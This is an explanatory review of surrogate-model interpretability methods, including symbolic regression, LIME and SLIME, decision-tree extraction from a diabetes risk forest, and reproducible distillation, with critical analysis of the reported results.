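Symbolic regression can also show that a network has not learned a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force and ran PySR on 1,000 of its force predictions, with the two masses and the distance as inputs.

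Under Newton's law of gravitation, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance. PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas do not contain r.

To check that the search itself was not at fault, the researchers built a simple control model that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions on all five samples.

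Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That goes a little too far, because they don't report how closely the five formulas match the transformer's answers. A safer conclusion is that the answers follow no short law in these variables and that PySR returned whatever fitted best.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and limited the network's input to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's equation requires. They could then recover the force from the network's activations using a linear function, with an R² of about 0.999.

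With 100 past positions, the R² for the force was only about 0.9, but Liu and colleagues could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. This network also predicted better over long periods. It seems to continue a curve, as Kepler did, without computing a force. They extracted no equation and had to know in advance which quantities to look for. Still, their result fits the particle experiments, where the network's design also determined whether there was a law to find.

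### Heat and chaos

The clearest equation in the SymTorch paper describes heat in one dimension. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten temperature readings and penalized it for violating the heat equation. They then queried the network at 5,000 random positions and times, and PySR found sin(3.144*x*)·e^(−1.981*t*) in about five minutes. The exact solution is sin(π*x*)·e^(−1.974*t*). The equation is easy to read because it is short and its only inputs, position and time, have plain meanings.

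The Lorenz system is harder. Its three equations describe a chaotic motion that loops around two lobes, and small differences in the starting point grow quickly. Tan and colleagues hid its three variables by mixing them into ten observed ones. Their network compresses the ten numbers to three, predicts how the three will change, and converts the result back to ten. PySR replaced the middle component with three equations.

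On the second half of the trajectory that supplied the training data, the network's mean squared error was 8.2 and the equations' was 15.7. Both are small next to the variance of 8,631. Further training of the outer layers around the equations lowered the equations' error to 12.7. On 200 new trajectories, the equations had much lower error than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to the single trajectory it was trained on.

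The recovered equations are much less tidy than Lorenz's. His first one says that a variable changes at a rate of 10 times the difference between two variables. With *h*₀, *h*₁ and *h*₂ for the compressed variables, one of the recovered equations is

$$\dot h_0=(11.59-0.14h_2)(h_2-h_0)+(0.82h_1+4.16)(h_1+0.50h_2+0.61h_0+7.09)-34.48$$

Part of the difference arises because the network was free to choose any linear mixture of the original variables. But Lorenz's equations multiply at most two variables together, and a linear change of variables preserves this limit, so the products of three variables in the other two recovered equations must be errors of the network or of the search.

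### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues also used equations to speed up Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. Each of its 28 layers contains a feed-forward block that expands a list of 1,536 numbers to 8,960 and compresses it again. PySR cannot search over so many variables, so they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, and kept 32 directions for the input and 8 for the output. They then replaced each block with eight equations in up to 32 variables.

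They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that come next. The original model scored 10.79. For comparison, they ran a version that compressed the input and output with PCA but kept the original block in between, and another that removed the block. They started with the blocks that did the least damage when changed.

| Blocks changed | Perplexity rise, equations | Perplexity rise, PCA only | Perplexity rise, block removed | Speed gain, equations | Memory saved, equations |
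|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 26.8% |

When they replace one to three blocks, the equations do no more damage than PCA alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that this damage comes from reducing the dimensions and not from the equations. That is correct, but the equations are still poor surrogates for the original block, though they may copy the compressed block well. The damage is 0.57 when one block is removed and 0.44 when it is replaced, so the equations restore only about a fifth of what the block contributed.

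With four or more blocks, PCA alone is clearly worse than the equations, and with seven it is worse than removing the blocks. If compression caused all the damage, PCA alone and the equations would perform equally well. One possible reason for the gap is that the original blocks react badly to inputs distorted by earlier compression, while the simpler equations react less. The researchers did not test this. In the model's second layer, however, which they never chose for replacement, PCA alone raised perplexity by 4.8 and the equations raised it by 1,982.

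Tan and colleagues say that the models with one to seven replaced blocks lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among open models of similar size. Their figures support this only for up to four replaced blocks. With five, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. Such comparisons are rough because different model families divide text into different tokens.

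In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) also use a distilled equation mainly for speed rather than readability. The equation imitates a physical system, and an optimizer uses it to find inputs predicted to violate a safety requirement. They then test each input on the real system, so a mistake in the equation wastes one experiment but does not produce a false alarm.

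### LIME and SLIME

When no short equation fits a model everywhere, one may still fit near a single input. LIME fits its linear model to random variations of the input and gives the closer ones more weight. SLIME, which Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani introduced in 2025, fits an equation instead and adds real data points from nearby. SymTorch includes a version that looks for the equation *s* that minimizes

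$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{synthetic}}e^{-\lVert x^{*}-z\rVert^{2}/\sigma^{2}}\,[f(z)-s(z)]^{2}+M\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{neighbours}}[f(z)-s(z)]^{2}$$

Here *f* is the black box, *x*\* is the input to explain, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A synthetic point at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has 0.02. Real neighbours all have weight *M*, however far away they are.

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight data sets, at five points in each. SLIME used 500 synthetic points and 10 to 100 real neighbours, so it needed at most about 600 queries per explanation, compared with roughly 10,000 for LORE. The paper gives no running times for this test.

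SLIME was usually more faithful to the black box than LIME. On the six classification data sets, it matched the black box's probabilities at the chosen point at least as well as LIME in 29 of 30 cases. It was less reliable in the neighbourhood of the point. Around one point in an income data set, its cross-entropy, a measure that penalises confident errors, was 15.9, compared with 1.2 for LIME.

On the two regression data sets, SLIME had a higher R² than LIME at all ten points. However, SLIME's R² was negative at four of them, which means a constant would have fitted better. LIME's R² was as low as −74. Part of SLIME's advantage may come from the researchers' use of LIME's default settings, which sample far more widely than the small neighbourhoods in which they scored both methods.

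The equations also vary in readability. For one district in a California house-price data set, SLIME returned −0.36*x*₂ + 1.43*x*₀/*x*₅. In the data set's standard order, *x*₀ is income, *x*₂ is number of rooms and *x*₅ is household size. The equation is easy to understand, but its R² is −0.17, so it misdescribes the model.

### Can people read the equations?

Tan and colleagues also treated a whole language model as a black box. They gave arithmetic questions to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones, and fitted equations to its answers. Each search took 5 to 15 minutes. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the software chose

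$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

The first part of the equation is the correct product, and Tan and colleagues interpret the rest as a systematic error. The equation predicts an answer that is 165 too low for 484 × 726 and 26 too low for 485 × 726. The sine of a whole number in radians can change a lot from one number to the next, which makes it convenient for fitting scattered mistakes. The model is unlikely to compute anything like this.

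The Pareto front also included the plain product and the correct equations for addition and for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but more complicated equations scored better. A reader could conclude either that the model multiplies correctly or that it has a strange bias, depending on which equation they take from the front.

The other formulas raise more basic doubts. The formula for counting the 1s in a six-digit string ignores the last two digits, and as printed it gives −4.8 for a string of six zeros. The temperature formula converts 30 °C to 32 °F instead of 86 °F. Tan and colleagues say the model mostly got the conversions right, so the printed formula is probably missing a term. They don't report fidelity for any of the four formulas.

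An equation is also hard to read if its variables have no meaning. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) evolved formulas that classify texts and images from their embeddings, the lists of numbers a transformer converts them into. The formulas classified handwritten digits with an F1 score of 0.991, using 17 of the 1,024 numbers in each embedding. The median formula had 15 nodes for digits and 270 for deciding whether a caption matches an image.

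Even the short formulas show only how to combine, for example, the 112th number with the 687th. Nobody knows what those numbers stand for, and the transformer that produces them is still a black box. Khorshidi and colleagues call their formulas surrogates but trained and tested them on the true labels, so the scores measure accuracy, not fidelity.

A verbal explanation might help readers who are not used to formulas, if it is correct. To check this, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, have one copy of a language model, Llama 3 8B, describe a PySR formula in words and a second copy reconstruct the formula from the description alone. A program then compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs. The description passes if their outputs never differ by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the target variable. If it fails, the first copy writes a more detailed description,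 up to five levels of detail.

Of 250 runs, 84% passed, taking an average of about five minutes on an ordinary computer. The formulas had only 3 to 17 nodes, and the pass rate fell to 62% on the data set where they were consistently longest. Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test whether people understood the descriptions. A description will usually need nearly exact coefficients to pass such a strict comparison, so it may be little more than the formula written out in words.

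The test also checks only the step from formula to text. On one synthetic data set, PySR's formulas explained at most 30% of the variance, yet 90% of the runs passed. If the formula were a surrogate for a neural network, a description could likewise pass while misrepresenting the network.

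## Sampling a decision tree from a diabetes risk model

An analyst who can query a black box freely can add as many inputs to the original data as are needed to train the surrogate. Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a quantity from randomly drawn inputs, can supply them. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used it to imitate a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees that vote) that classified patients as being at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes.

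The data came from the medical records of 578 patients at one healthcare provider, 404 for training and 174 for testing. Each record had 384 features. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer companion paper by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, lists almost the same set: age, gender, the 200 most frequent diagnoses, the 150 most frequent medications and 30 lab tests. Most of these features are yes-or-no codes.

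### Why deep branches run out of data

If every split halves the group, a tree that starts with 404 patients has about 13 left in each branch after five splits and about 6 after six. The learning algorithm must then choose among 384 features using only six patients. If every feature were a coin toss unrelated to diabetes, each would have a 2 in 64 chance of dividing the six patients exactly as the forest does, or exactly the opposite way, so about 12 of the 384 features would look like perfect tests. Most real diagnoses occur in far fewer than half of patients, but the algorithm can still pick a test that happens to fit a handful of patients and fails on new ones.

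Replacing the true outcomes with the forest's predictions doesn't solve this, because there are still only six patients. Bastani and colleagues therefore generate more inputs for such nodes, as TREPAN does, but they draw them differently and don't compare the two methods.

### The algorithm

1. Fit a distribution *P* to the training patients. Here *P* is a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves.
2. Start with a single leaf, labelled with the forest's most common answer.
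3. At each new leaf, draw *n* inputs from the part of *P* that reaches it, and query the forest about each one. For the diabetes forest, *n* was 1,000.
4. Find the feature and threshold that give the largest gain at that leaf.
5. Split the leaf with the highest gain in the whole tree, label the two new leaves with the forest's majority answers, and return to step 3.
6. Stop when the tree reaches its size limit or no split has any gain.

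The gain measures how much a split reduces Gini impurity. With *C* for any set of conditions on the input, and *A* for the conditions on the path to the leaf, the two formulas are

$$H(f,C)=\Big(1-\sum_{y}\Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^{2}\Big)\cdot\Pr[C]$$

$$G(i,t)=H(f,A)-H(f,L)-H(f,U)$$

Here *L* is *A* with the added condition that feature *i* is at most *t*, and *U* is *A* with the added condition that feature *i* is above *t*. The expression in large brackets is the impurity, which is the chance that the forest predicts different classes for two random inputs from the region. It is 0 if all the predictions agree and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two classes. The factor Pr[*C*] is the share of all inputs that fall in the region.

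Suppose that 20% of inputs reach a leaf and the forest classifies half of them as high risk. The leaf's impurity is 0.5, so *H* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A test on cholesterol splits the leaf into equal halves, with 90% of inputs classified as high risk in one and 10% in the other. Each half has an impurity of 0.18 and an *H* of 0.018, so the gain is 0.1 − 0.036 = 0.064. At another leaf, which only 5% of inputs reach, even a perfect test could gain no more than 0.025. The algorithm therefore splits the first leaf.

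Sampling 1,000 points for each node of a 31-node tree takes about 31,000 queries. Running them on a forest on the analyst's own computer takes little computation, but sending them to a commercial service could be expensive. Bastani and colleagues don't report running times in seconds, only that their method was roughly three to four times faster than the program they used to learn rule lists.

### Drawing inputs for one leaf

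The simplest way to get inputs for a leaf is rejection sampling, which draws from all of *P* and discards any point that does not satisfy the conditions on the path. If each split halves the probability, one draw in 2⁵ = 32 reaches a leaf at depth five, so keeping 1,000 points takes 32,000 draws on average. At depth ten, it takes more than a million. If the path requires a diagnosis that 1% of patients have, that condition alone means an average of 100 draws for each point kept.

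Bastani and colleagues avoid this waste by drawing directly from the leaf's region, so that every draw is usable. Their mixture of Gaussians makes this easy. Each cluster *j* of patients has a weight φⱼ and, for every feature *i*, a mean μⱼᵢ and a standard deviation σⱼᵢ. The Gaussians are "axis-aligned", which means that features are independent within a cluster, so links between features can come only from differences between clusters. For example, one cluster may contain mostly young, healthy patients and another mostly older ones with high blood pressure.

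The conditions on a path reduce to at most one lower bound *s*ᵢ and one upper bound *t*ᵢ for each feature, since "over 60" makes "over 50" redundant. The program first adjusts the weight of each cluster by the share of the cluster that lies within all the bounds:

$$\tilde\varphi_j\propto\varphi_j\prod_i\big[\Phi(b_{ji})-\Phi(a_{ji})\big]$$

Here *a*ⱼᵢ = (*s*ᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ is the lower bound, measured in standard deviations from the cluster's mean, and *b*ⱼᵢ is the upper bound, measured the same way. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The program picks a cluster at random according to the new weights, then draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, truncated at the bounds.

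For example, two clusters of equal weight might have mean ages of 40 and 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, and a leaf might cover patients over 50. About 16% of the first cluster and 84% of the second are over 50, so those become the new weights. If the program picks the second cluster, it draws an age from the part of that cluster's bell curve above 50 and all other features from their usual curves.

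Direct sampling needs fewer draws than rejection sampling, but not necessarily fewer queries to the black box. The conditions concern only the inputs, so rejection sampling can discard inputs that don't meet them before querying the black box. The reduction in draws matters most when the tree is deep or inputs rarely meet the conditions.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let *T*\* be the tree that the algorithm would build with unlimited samples, and *T* the tree that it builds with *n* samples at each node. Bastani and colleagues prove that for any positive ε and δ, however small, some *n* is large enough that

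$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[T(x)=T^{*}(x)]\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works down from the root. With enough samples, the estimated gain is close to the true gain at every threshold, so the best estimated threshold is close to the best true one. Almost the same inputs then reach the nodes below, and the argument repeats there. The theorem assumes that *P* has a continuous, bounded density over a limited range and that no two splits tie for the best. A Gaussian mixture meets the first condition once its far tails are cut off.

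The theorem is about *T*\*, which may itself differ from the black box. More samples remove sampling error, but a tree with 16 leaves may still be too small to imitate a forest. *T*\* also may not be the best tree of its size, because the algorithm is greedy and chooses each split for its immediate gain. Suppose that the forest classifies a patient as high risk when exactly one of two independent conditions is present, and that each is present in half of all patients. Splitting on either condition alone gives no gain, so the algorithm may stop at a single leaf that agrees with the forest for only half of patients, even though a tree with three tests would match it.

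The agreement also holds over *P*, the fitted mixture, and the distribution of real patients may differ from it. The theorem doesn't give a value for *n*.

A second theorem in the companion paper concerns the black box itself, for yes-or-no features. With *d* features, a tree of depth *d* + 1 reproduces the black box exactly with high probability, given enough samples. The required number grows in proportion to 2^(*d*+3), which is more than 10¹¹⁵ for 382 features, so the result has no practical use for these patients. The tree could also be far too large to read. Bastani and colleagues observed that people had difficulty with trees of more than 32 leaves.

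### Fidelity to the black boxes

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees that CART learned from the same black box's outputs, but only on the original training inputs. The table gives medians over 20 random training/test splits. Higher is better for F1 scores and percentages, and lower is better for mean squared error (MSE).

| Data set | Black box | Black box's own score | Fidelity, sampled tree | Fidelity, CART |
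|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Forest | 0.966 F1 | 0.957 F1 | 0.945 F1 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.951 F1 | 0.956 F1 | 0.949 F1 |
| Dermatology | Forest | 0.994 F1 | 0.970 F1 | 0.967 F1 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.988 F1 | 0.997 F1 | 0.964 F1 |
| Prostate cancer | Forest | 0.749 F1 | 0.900 F1 | 0.818 F1 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.723 F1 | 0.842 F1 | 0.820 F1 |
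| Car fuel economy | Forest | 8.62 MSE | 2.29 MSE | 2.51 MSE |
| Car fuel economy | Neural network | 13.77 MSE | 2.37 MSE | 2.59 MSE |
| Student grades | Forest | 4.47 MSE | 0.40 MSE | 0.64 MSE |
| Student grades | Neural network | 6.60 MSE | 4.27 MSE | 5.10 MSE |
| Mountain car | Controller | reward −140.0 | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pendulum | Controller | reward −638.2 | 0.56 MSE | 1.66 MSE |

The sampled tree was more faithful than the CART tree in all 12 cases, though often only slightly. A tree can beat CART and still be a poor surrogate. Grades run from 0 to 20, and an MSE of 4.27 means the tree typically missed the neural network's prediction by about two points. The network typically missed the true grade by about two and a half points.

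A small difference in fidelity can produce a large difference in performance. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a shorter workshop version, also tests the trees as controllers for keeping a pole upright on a cart by moving the cart left or right. The sampled tree agreed with the original controller on 86.8% of test cases and CART's tree on 83.8%. But the sampled tree earned a reward of 190, compared with the original's 200, while CART's earned only 35.6. Average agreement doesn't show whether the disagreements occur when the pole is about to fall.

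Bastani and colleagues also compared their method with Breiman and Shang's born-again trees on the diabetes forest and the cart controller, using the same Gaussian mixture for both methods. The born-again method uses rejection sampling, so it had few new inputs for the deeper nodes. The trees built by direct sampling were more faithful at every size and varied less between runs.

The sampled trees were also more faithful than rule lists. On the diabetes forest, fidelity measured by AUC was 0.94 for the sampled tree and at most 0.87 for the rule list and an ordinary tree. However, the rule list learned only from the 404 training patients, without generated ones, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of trees from the benefit of extra data.

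The forest's own F1 score on the true diagnoses was only 0.24. Since 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, labeling everyone high risk would have scored about 0.21. The companion paper reports a much stronger result, an AUC of 0.84, for a forest trained on the same provider's patients. A model can rank patients well but use a poor cutoff between high and low risk, which may have happened here. Because the tree imitates the forest's yes-or-no answers, a faithful tree would also reproduce the errors caused by a poor cutoff.

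The evidence for using a forest at all was also limited. A rule list trained directly on the diagnoses had an AUC of 0.80, which was 0.04 lower than the forest's, and the test set contained only about 20 patients with diabetes, too few for that difference to be strong evidence.

### The user study

Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning five questions about a 31-node tree and five about a rule list, both extracted from the diabetes forest. One question was which group of patients a programme to stop smoking should target to reduce diabetes risk. The students answered more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger (p = 0.02).

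The difference was clearest on a question about conditional structure. The rule list begins roughly like this: if the patient is under 41, low risk; otherwise, if they take the painkiller tramadol, high risk; otherwise, if they take a certain arthritis drug, low risk. Six more lines follow, but they can't affect anyone who takes the arthritis drug. Only 65% of the students recognized this, and many kept applying the later rules. On the corresponding question about the tree, 91% answered correctly.

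The two questions could not be identical because each had to fit its own model, so some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. In a second part of the study, which used a 15-node tree and a set of rules for the cart controller, the difference in accuracy was not significant.

Understanding the surrogate is useful only if its answers hold for the forest. The researchers checked this for four of the five diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rule list's answers matched on three. But they computed the forest's answers using patients generated from *P*, so the check depends on how realistic those patients are.

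### Nail fungus and visits to the doctor

The most useful discovery came from the part of the tree covering patients over 50 with high cholesterol who have not had a pre-operative examination. The tree classifies these patients as high risk by default, but as low risk if they have nail fungus, abdominal pain or blood in the urine, or take arthritis medication.

Bastani and colleagues showed the tree to three physicians, who found this surprising. None of these conditions protects against diabetes, and nail fungus is more common among people with diabetes. The physicians suggested that patients with more diagnoses had seen a doctor more often, and that the doctor would probably have noticed their risk and advised them to change their diet or habits.

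The researchers tested the idea on 9,370 patients of 375 other providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in patients with no visits in the past year than in those with one. The share with diabetes rose again with more visits, as expected if sicker people see doctors more often. The records don't include the advice patients received, so the physicians' explanation remains a hypothesis. Some people who rarely see a doctor may also come only when they already have symptoms, which would produce the same pattern.

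Either way, the forest could harm patients if a clinic used it to decide who gets preventive care. It might classify patients as low risk because they had been receiving care, and the clinic might then stop that care.

A list of the forest's most influential features would not have revealed the problem, because none of the features in this part of the tree was among the top 40. Abdominal pain was almost uncorrelated with diabetes among all patients (0.008) but negatively correlated with it among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098).

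The workshop paper includes a test in which the researchers knew what the tree should show. They trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and wrongly included the time until it returned as a feature. They then extracted ten trees of only seven nodes each. The time until return appeared in all ten trees and was at the root of six.

A feature's absence from an extracted tree is weaker evidence about the model than its presence. Gender appeared in seven of ten trees extracted from forests that predict student grades. In the other three cases, the forest's average predictions for male and female students still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points, compared with 0.31 to 0.70 points in the seven cases where gender appeared.

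### The weakness of Gaussian patients

A bell curve describes a yes-or-no variable poorly. If 1 means that a patient has a diagnosis and 0 that they don't, the generated patients will have values such as 0.37 or −0.08. The forest can process these numbers, because a tree trained on zeros and ones usually splits at 0.5 and so treats 0.37 as "no". But the proportion of generated patients who count as having the diagnosis can be badly wrong. A single bell curve with the right mean and spread exceeds 0.5 about 33% of the time for a diagnosis that 30% of patients have, which is close enough, but less than once in two million draws for a diagnosis that 1% have.

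A mixture can do better, because one cluster may contain the patients who have the code. But 404 patients are too few to fit a separate cluster for each of 350 diagnoses and medications. TREPAN did not have this problem, because Craven and Shavlik sampled discrete features according to their observed frequencies.

The problem may affect what Bastani and colleagues concluded about differences between providers. The diagnosis "impaired fasting glucose", a form of pre-diabetes, never appeared in the trees extracted for the first provider, where 1% of patients had it, but did appear in those for a second provider, where 10% had it. They attribute this to differences in the patients' records. They may be right, but the sampling could have kept the diagnosis out of the first provider's trees even if the forest relied on it. Leaving it out would hardly have changed fidelity on real test patients,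 because so few of them had the diagnosis.

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested how often sampling for local surrogates produces unrealistic inputs, generating synthetic people around real records in a census data set, using five numerical features. With independent Gaussians, 72.9% of the synthetic people were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features did not help (73.2%), because a Gaussian centred on zero still produces negative values half the time. Drawing whole records from nearby real people produced no impossible cases.

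Another test compared surrogates with the black box on real people nearby. The mean squared difference was 0.017 for surrogates fitted to LIME's random inputs and 0.006 for those fitted to real records. Burger warns that LIME's inputs also covered a wider area, so their Gaussian shape may not explain the larger difference.

*Approximation Trees* (2018) describes another way to generate inputs. It starts from the real records that reach a node, adds a little noise to the continuous features, and occasionally moves a discrete feature to a neighbouring category. The generated patients stay close to real ones, but few records reach a deep node, so the patients generated there will all resemble the same handful of people. As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring exact surrogates to match the black box only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions close to the data. Bastani and colleagues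 left richer input distributions for future work.

### Growing a tree from contradictions

The system in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) avoids the problem by generating no inputs. The paper uses a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes freezes in front of an unexpected obstacle. A supervisor must then decide whether the robot should plan a new route, wait or call a human. The black box is GPT-6 Luna, a large language model that can make this decision but takes about 1.5 seconds. The system distils the model's answers into a decision tree while the robot is working.

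Every two seconds, a program describes the situation using 13 features in a fixed order, such as how long the robot has been stationary and what is blocking its route. Each rule in the tree consists of values for the first few features and an action. If a trusted rule fits the situation, the robot follows it. Otherwise, the program queries the language model and compares its answer with any untrusted rule that fits:

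- If there is no such rule, the answer becomes a new one, usually with three features.
- If the answer agrees with the rule, the rule gains support. The program trusts it once the language model has confirmed it in two separate episodes.
- If the answer contradicts the rule, the program splits the rule at the first feature on which the old and new situations differ.

The tree therefore grows deeper only where a simpler rule has failed, while Bastani and colleagues' algorithm queries the black box 1,000 times at every node.

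The program stops querying the language model once it relies on a rule, so a bad rule could remain in use. Ceder and colleagues address this by replaying each episode in the simulator without the action the rule prescribed. The program retires a rule after ten of its actions have proved unnecessary or harmful, if at most one has proved necessary. In all three runs, it retired a rule that required waiting for every pedestrian ahead. The rule had seemed successful because pedestrians usually walk on anyway.

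After 200 training layouts, the researchers froze the tree and tested it on 20 new layouts in which the robot's controller always failed without a supervisor. The tree handled 18.3 correctly on average, compared with 16.3 for the language model alone and 18 for handwritten rules. Each tree had about 30 rules, needed 73 to 81 queries in total, which cost less than two US cents, and takes about six millionths of a second to give an answer.

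Ceder and colleagues measure the tree's success but not its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the language model. The tree gets better results than the language model, so it isn't an exact copy. Part of its advantage may be speed, since the language model's answers took effect about eight control cycles (1.6 seconds) after the report.

The method also depends on people to choose the 13 features and their thresholds, and the researchers have tested it only in simulation. Only 41% of the actions the trees triggered during training were necessary, compared with 67% for the handwritten rules. When the robot drove the same layout repeatedly, the language model sometimes generated the same bad rule again after the program had removed it, and in two runs the rule returned to the tree.

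## How many samples make a surrogate repeatable

The tree that a sampling algorithm extracts depends partly on which random inputs it draws, so an analyst who runs it twice on the same black box can get two different trees and draw different conclusions from them. To measure this, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared every pair. They counted a node as matching if both trees tested the same feature at the same threshold there. With 2,000 samples, 52% of the nodes matched on average, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. A third of the nodes still differed with the larger sample, though some may have differed only by a small shift in the threshold.

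The 31-node tree in the user study was chosen at random and built with only 1,000 inputs per node. Another run would probably have given the students a tree with about half its nodes different.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, call this problem Monte Carlo variability. The black box is itself uncertain, because different training data would have produced a different model, but more queries reduce only the Monte Carlo variability.

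### Two nearly tied splits

Suppose an analyst wants a tree with a single test. A test on age matches the black box on 80% of all inputs, and a test on cholesterol matches it on 79%. Only the age test matches on 12% of inputs, and only the cholesterol test matches on 11%. The analyst has to estimate these percentages from *n* random inputs.

Each input scores 1 if only age matches, −1 if only cholesterol matches, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the estimated gap between the tests. The true gap is 0.01, and a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.48, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.48/√*n*. The table gives the chance that cholesterol matches more of the sampled inputs than age does, and the last column repeats the calculation for a gap one tenth as large.

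| Inputs | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 42% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.1% | 2% |

With 1,000 inputs and a gap of one point, two analysts would choose different tests 38% of the time. If the gap is a tenth as large, they need a hundred times as many inputs for the same reliability. In a larger tree, choosing a different test at the root also changes which inputs reach each node below it.

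### Would the leader win again?

Zhou and colleagues turn this calculation into a test that works for any kind of surrogate. Let *L*(*g*) be the average loss of a surrogate *g* against the black box on *n* inputs. The gap between a rival *j* and the current leader is

$$d_j=L(g_j)-L(g_{\text{leader}})$$

If the analyst drew *n* new inputs, the new gap would roughly follow a bell curve centred on *d*ⱼ with variance 2σⱼ²/*n*, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference in loss on a single input. The 2 is there because both the old gap and the new one contain sampling error. The chance that the rival would win the second time is therefore

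$$p_j=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_j\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_j}\right)$$

To bring this chance below α, the analyst needs a sample of size

$$n'>\frac{2Z_\alpha^2\sigma_j^2}{d_j^2}$$

where *Z*_α is 1.645 for α = 5%. If age leads cholesterol by one point on 1,000 inputs, *p* is 32% and the rule gives about 12,400 inputs. If cholesterol happens to lead by a point, the rule gives the same number, and with that many inputs age will lead in 99% of runs.

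With several rivals, the analyst adds up their *p*-values. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that any of them would replace the leader. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs and query the black box.
2. Generate candidate surrogates. For trees, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 of them on separate random samples. For formulas, they took the last generation of a genetic search with a population of 10,000.
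3. Group the candidates by structure and keep the best one in each group. Two trees have the same structure if they test the same features in the same places, whatever the thresholds. Two formulas have the same structure if they differ only in their constants.
4. Find the leader and add up its rivals' *p*-values.
5. If the sum is above 5%, calculate a larger sample size and return to step 2 with new inputs. Stop at 100,000 inputs in any case.

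They tried this on random forests trained on two breast cancer datasets, one from mammograms and one from cell samples. The surrogates were trees with three levels of tests, rule lists with up to three rules, and small formulas using only addition and multiplication. They kept each forest fixed and repeated the distillation 100 times. The table shows how many runs returned the most common structure.

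| Data | Surrogate | 1,000 inputs, no test | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammograms | Rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammograms | Formula | 66% | 83% |
| Cell samples | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Cell samples | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Cell samples | Formula | 48% | 95% |

The mammogram rule lists show why an analyst can't simply repeat a small run and keep the most common answer. Without the test, the most common list appeared in 21% of runs, but with the test it appeared in only 1%. The list that was most common with the test had ranked third without it, at 19%.

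The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the test from the effect of the extra data, since the runs without the test never had more than 1,000 inputs. A fixed sample of 100,000 might have done as well. The advantage of the test is that the analyst learns when a smaller sample is enough.

Structure is also an imperfect measure of whether two explanations agree. Many of the rival trees for the cell samples differ in whether they test the radius, perimeter or area of the cell nuclei, which are nearly interchangeable measures of size, so two analysts with such trees would learn much the same thing. But two trees with the same structure can have different thresholds and classify some patients differently.

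Zhou and colleagues report neither the surrogates' fidelity nor the running times. A single round at the sample limit could take about ten million queries if each of the 100 candidate trees needs as many inputs as the test does.

The method also fails for large trees. On the cell data, it made the structures of trees with up to seven levels of tests no more repeatable, because too many candidates performed almost equally well. A theorem in the paper shows that the chance of needing another round falls roughly exponentially as *n*η² grows, where η is the smallest gap between any two candidates divided by its standard deviation. Larger trees have more near-ties, which makes η smaller.

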